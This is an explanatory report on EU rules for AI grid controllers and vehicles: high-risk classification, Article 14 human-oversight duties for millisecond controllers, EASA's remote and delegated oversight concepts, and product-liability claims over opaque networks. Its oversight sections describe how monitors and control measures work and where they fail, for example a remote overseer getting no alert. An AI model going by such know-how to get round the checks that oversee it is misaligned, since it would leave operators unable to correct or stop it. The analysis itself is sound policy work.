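The main duties in the EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can qualify in two ways. It may be a product, or a product's safety component, that EU law requires an independent body to assess, as with most insulin-dosing devices. Or it may have a use listed in the Act, such as a safety component in road traffic, in critical digital infrastructure, or in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water.

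Cars and aircraft have their own safety laws, so only a few of the Act's provisions apply to them directly. The Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

How the Act treats a grid controller depends on whether it is a safety component. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, defines this as a component meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. AI that serves only to optimise performance does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A neural network that sets generator voltages to reduce the energy lost in power lines has an economic purpose, but it seems to qualify because a bad setting could trip power plants.

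The Commission's draft guidelines, published two months before the amendment, are narrower. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a system is high-risk under the guidelines only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity and a government has designated the company using it as a "critical entity". The same neural network could therefore be high-risk at a national grid company but not at a small local one.

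The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives draft examples, including these:

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Adjusting traffic lights in response to traffic | Analysing traffic flow without changing any signals |
| Detecting anomalies in grid data to support decisions on stability or shutdown | Detecting anomalies in grid data for an operator to check |
| Monitoring water pressure | Warning a grid control centre of a likely outage |

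The two anomaly examples are hard to tell apart because an operator makes the decision in both. None of the electricity examples is a network that controls voltage itself.

The Act's preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect people or property but that the infrastructure does not need to function. Read literally, this would cover an alarm next to the main controller but not the controller itself. The Commission follows the same logic in one of its examples, comparing a detector of heavy loads on weak bridges to an emergency button because staff can manage the bridge without it. But a preamble does not bind courts the way the articles do, and the amended definition expressly includes components whose failure is dangerous, so a developer of a grid controller would be unwise to rely on the exemption.

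Eurelectric, the European electricity industry association, asked the Commission for a narrow definition that would exclude "supportive or peripheral algorithms", and most of the draft examples for electricity exclude them.

### When the duties start

As of December 2026, none of these duties is in force. The Act originally applied them to listed uses, such as grid control, from 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The July amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for products, such as medical devices.

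Systems already on the market on those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. According to the amendment's preamble, one unit on the market by then exempts every later unit of the same type and model. A manufacturer that installs its first controller in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it unchanged for years without meeting the oversight duty. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

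It is less clear whether retraining counts as a significant design change. An operator that retrains its network twice a week, as the team in Jiangsu did, might lose the exemption within days or keep it indefinitely.

### What Article 14 requires

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text of the oversight duty, developers have to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The people in charge must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

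- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

The oversight measures have to match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The developer can build them in, specify them for the operator to carry out, or do both.

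### Oversight of a controller that acts in milliseconds

Suppose a network adjusts the voltage on a 400-kilovolt grid 50 times a second, and an operator needs 55 seconds to notice a fault, understand it and press a stop button. The network issues 2,750 commands in that time. Whether the button helps depends on how quickly the fault develops. In this table, the voltage starts at 415 kilovolts and the legal limit is 435, as in Spain.

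| How fast the voltage rises | Time until it reaches the limit | Result of pressing the button after 55 s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kV per minute | 20 minutes | In time |
| 15 kV in 30 seconds, as in parts of Spain in 2025 | 40 seconds | 15 seconds late |
| 20 kV in one second | 1 second | 54 seconds late |

This controller does not comply with a strict reading of Article 14, which requires that the operator be able to override or reverse its output "in any particular situation". In the two faster cases, the operator cannot do so before the voltage passes the limit.

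Under a permissive reading of "as appropriate and proportionate", a display and a stop button would be enough when no person can intervene within a second, because requiring intervention would not be appropriate. *Human oversight of AI systems*, published by In Principle, similarly concludes from a related passage that lawmakers probably did not mean to require every high-risk system to have built-in constraints it cannot override, since these are necessary only "where appropriate".

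A middle view is that people can oversee a fast controller by supervising its limits. They decide in advance what range of commands it may give and when it must shut down, and an automatic device enforces those decisions. They then watch how often the device intervenes and take the controller out of service if the device intervenes too often. Spain's AI supervisory agency supports a similar approach in a non-binding guide (AESIA, 2025). It accepts that human intervention in every decision cycle is often neither possible nor desirable, and adds that less human oversight calls for more demanding verification.

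This middle view fits the text best. Article 14 does require people to confirm individual decisions in one case, remote biometric identification, where two people generally have to do so. Lawmakers could have required the same for infrastructure but did not. The permissive reading has a different weakness. Oversight is meant to reduce risk, and a button that people can only press too late does not reduce it.

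Overseeing a system by supervising its limits would still have to meet two conditions. First, the duty applies while the system is in use, so an engineer who sets the limits and then leaves has not overseen it. Second, the system has to halt in a safe state. A grid carrying load has no safe halted state, so the stop button would need to transfer control to a conventional controller.

AESIA uses the example of a smart insulin pump to warn of what could happen if no doctor checked a wrong dose. Nobody can check a dose every five minutes, so people overseeing even this slower device would have to supervise the pattern of doses and the limits on them.

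The Commission has not settled the question. Its draft guidelines cover only which systems are high-risk, and it plans separate guidance on the requirements. Such guidance is not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively, and it has not had to do so because the duty does not yet apply.

### How aviation handles the absent human

Aviation regulators face the same problem and have gone further in describing what could replace a person. The EU's regulator, EASA, classifies AI by how much people delegate to it. The table is based on a paper EASA (2026) prepared for a conference of aviation authorities.

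| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Make decisions without interacting with it |
| 1 | Assists with information or decisions | Make the decisions |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically | Oversee it and work with it |
| 3 | Operates with advanced automation | Intervene rarely or not at all in real time |

On 10 November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA presents it as aviation's response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them (Levels 1 and 2). Bailey reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* that the agency planned a second proposal in 2026 to add the general framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation.

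EASA warns in its conference paper that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions. It also links the amount of checking to how much people rely on the output. If somebody fully and independently verifies what an AI tool produces, the tool may not need formal qualification. By that logic, a neural network for grid control would need less scrutiny if a power-flow program always checks its settings than if it acts on the grid directly.

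EASA followed with draft guidance on Level 3 applications, in which the person may be remote or not present at all, on 3 June 2026 (EASA, 2026). The agency took comments until 12 August. The document is a concept paper, so it does not bind manufacturers, but EASA intends it to inform future rules.

mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the draft, describes two replacements for continuous human oversight. With remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert. With delegated oversight, nobody is involved during operation, and an independent "operational oversight system" does the job of a human overseer. EASA designed both to satisfy Article 14.

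Remote oversight can fail because a system that misreads its situation may not raise an alert, a weakness that also appeared with robotaxis. Even if it does, a remote pilot might have time to follow the alert but little time to question it, as with ACAS Xu.

Delegated oversight, like the monitor in the Simplex architecture, can act fast enough, but it is debatable whether it counts as "human oversight". People choose what the monitor checks and can verify it beforehand, but nobody is watching for dangers they did not anticipate. If EASA adopts the idea, it will have accepted that an automatic check can perform a duty that the AI Act assigns to "natural persons", though a court might disagree.

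According to mefby, EASA also accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learning system. Developers would instead declare the conditions the system can handle and show that it stays within them. The draft would lower the required level of assurance by one step for AI that makes flying safer overall, but never for the most catastrophic kinds of failure.

Responsibility for an accident at Level 3 remains unsettled. In the conference paper, EASA lists responsibility under advanced automation among the questions for authorities to ask, but does not answer it.

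### Why a victim struggles to prove a defect

Product liability law makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. Under the EU's 1985 directive, an injured person has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them.

Damage is usually easy to prove, but an opaque network makes it difficult to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The manufacturer holds the recordings, the parameters and the test results, and may have replaced the network with a retrained version since the accident. Even with all the files, an expert may be unable to find a faulty line of code, because the parameters do not show why the network issued the command. One wrong output does not prove a defect, because the manufacturer can argue that every controller makes some errors and that this one makes fewer than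 people do.

### The revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised product liability directive, (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. Under the preamble, an older product counts as new from the date a software update or continued learning substantially modifies it.

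The directive covers movable goods, electricity and software, including AI systems, whether the software runs on a device or remotely. It excludes free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially. A company that develops a controller for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, so a grid operator could not avoid liability by building the controller in-house.

Claimants still have to prove their case, but the directive helps them in several ways. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets, and to present it in an understandable form. The court then has to presume that the product was defective if any of these is true:

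- The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary circumstances.

A further presumption is aimed at complex technology. If proving a defect or a causal link would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that the defect or the link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions.

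Once Article 14 of the AI Act applies, a victim seeking compensation could argue that a controller without an effective way to stop it breaches a mandatory safety requirement. The preamble to the EU's revised Product Liability Directive mentions a similar case, a product that lacks the logging equipment the law requires. Without that equipment, the manufacturer would have no logs to disclose.

### A hypothetical claim against a robotaxi company

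Suppose a robotaxi model goes on sale in 2028 with a single network that turns camera images into driving commands. One of the cars hits a cyclist at 14 metres per second without braking. The crash breaks her leg and destroys her bicycle.

1. She shows the court a passer-by's video in which she is in plain view 30 metres ahead of the car. The car needed 14 metres to stop, so it had 16 metres, or 1.1 seconds, in which to start braking. This makes her claim plausible.
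2. The court orders the company to disclose the car's recording, the version of the network it was using and the results of tests with cyclists.
3. Her expert replays the recording. The network again fails to brake, but the previous version brakes in time. Nobody can say why the new one does not.
4. Her lawyer argues that failing to brake for a visible cyclist is an obvious malfunction. If the judge disagrees, the replay still makes a defect likely, and the opacity of the network makes full proof excessively difficult.
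5. The company has to rebut the presumption or pay for her injury, her lost income and the bicycle.

The company might show that a parked lorry hid her until she was 10 metres away, too close for any car to stop. That would weaken the claim but might not defeat it, because full braking would still have roughly halved the car's speed at impact.

The company could also argue that nobody could have discovered the fault with the scientific knowledge available when it sold the car. The directive allows this defence unless a member state has excluded it. The replay test weakens the defence here because it revealed the fault using a known method. The company also cannot avoid liability by blaming a later update that was under its control.

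### A hypothetical claim after a grid failure

Suppose a faulty neural network controlling the grid raises the voltage in a town and destroys a family's refrigerator and a bakery's oven. Under the directive, the family can claim for the refrigerator, but the bakery cannot claim for its oven because the directive excludes property used only for work. The bakery cannot recover lost sales either. The directive would therefore not cover much of the economic cost of a blackout.

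The family could sue the network's developer or perhaps the grid operator, since electricity is also a product. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held a local grid operator liable under the older rules when excess voltage damaged a household's appliances. A complete loss of power is less clearly a defect in the electricity, because no electricity arrives. Someone whose breathing machine stopped in the blackout would do better to argue that the controller was defective.

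The claimant would have to show that the network probably played a part. This would be difficult in a collapse like the Iberian one, where many devices contributed and several plant owners had no fault records. If two manufacturers are liable for the same damage, each owes the victim the full amount, so the victim does not need to work out their shares.

The directive does not cover claims that an operator was careless, for example by ignoring alarms from a network that another company made. The Commission proposed a separate law to make such claims easier but withdrew it in 2025, so national negligence rules still apply.

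### The Florida verdict against Tesla

On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but needs constant supervision. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a T-junction at about 60 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside it, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

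Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, since he had taken his eyes off the road and was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, had monitored their attention poorly and had exaggerated what it could do. The jury divided the fault and the damages as follows:

| | Share of fault | Compensation | Punitive damages |
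|---|---|---|---|
| McGee | 67% | about $86 million | None |
| Tesla | 33% | about $43 million | $200 million |

McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. The verdict against Tesla totaled about $243 million. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn it or order a new trial. Tesla had said it would appeal.

Under the EU's revised directive, a driver's share of the fault does not reduce what a manufacturer owes an injured bystander, so Tesla would have owed the full compensation and could then have tried to recover part of it from McGee. But European courts usually award far smaller sums and rarely add punitive damages.

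The case also shows why disclosure matters, because most victims could not pay an expert to recover crash data. Tesla said it could not find a recording of what the car's computer had detected. The Washington Post later reported that an expert working for the plaintiffs had recovered the data from the car and found that the car had sent Tesla a copy soon after the crash. Tesla denied deliberately hiding the data.

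The jury could judge Tesla's decisions about warnings, roads and driver monitoring without examining the software's parameters or knowing why it failed to brake, so the verdict is weak evidence of how opacity itself affects liability. In Tempe, prosecutors charged only the operator, although people at Uber had made comparable decisions.

### A responsible company, named in advance

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", takes responsibility for how it drives. That company must have a good reputation and enough money to meet its obligations, and regulators can fine it or suspend the authorisation. If nobody in the car is expected to take over, a licensed operator is also responsible for overseeing its journeys.

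The safety standard must be at least that of careful and competent human drivers. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for how it drives. If the car asks that person to take over, the immunity continues for a transition period. The car must be able to cope safely if the person does not respond, so the company cannot rely on a slow or sleeping human as the last safeguard.

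The Act would not have protected either of the American drivers. The Tempe operator was testing an unfinished system, and Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that would not qualify as self-driving. The Act does restrict marketing that could make people think an unauthorised car can drive itself, which was one of the complaints against Tesla.

Victims do not have to prove a defect to get compensation. Under a British law from 2018, the car's insurer pays if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. This leaves the difficult argument over whether the network was defective to two companies that can afford experts. The insurer may still find it hard to win, because under Britain's product liability law, which follows the EU's 1985 directive, it is unsettled whether software on its own counts as a product.

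The government plans to bring the full system into operation in the second half of 2027. The system applies only to road vehicles, so it does not determine who would be liable for a network that controls a power grid.
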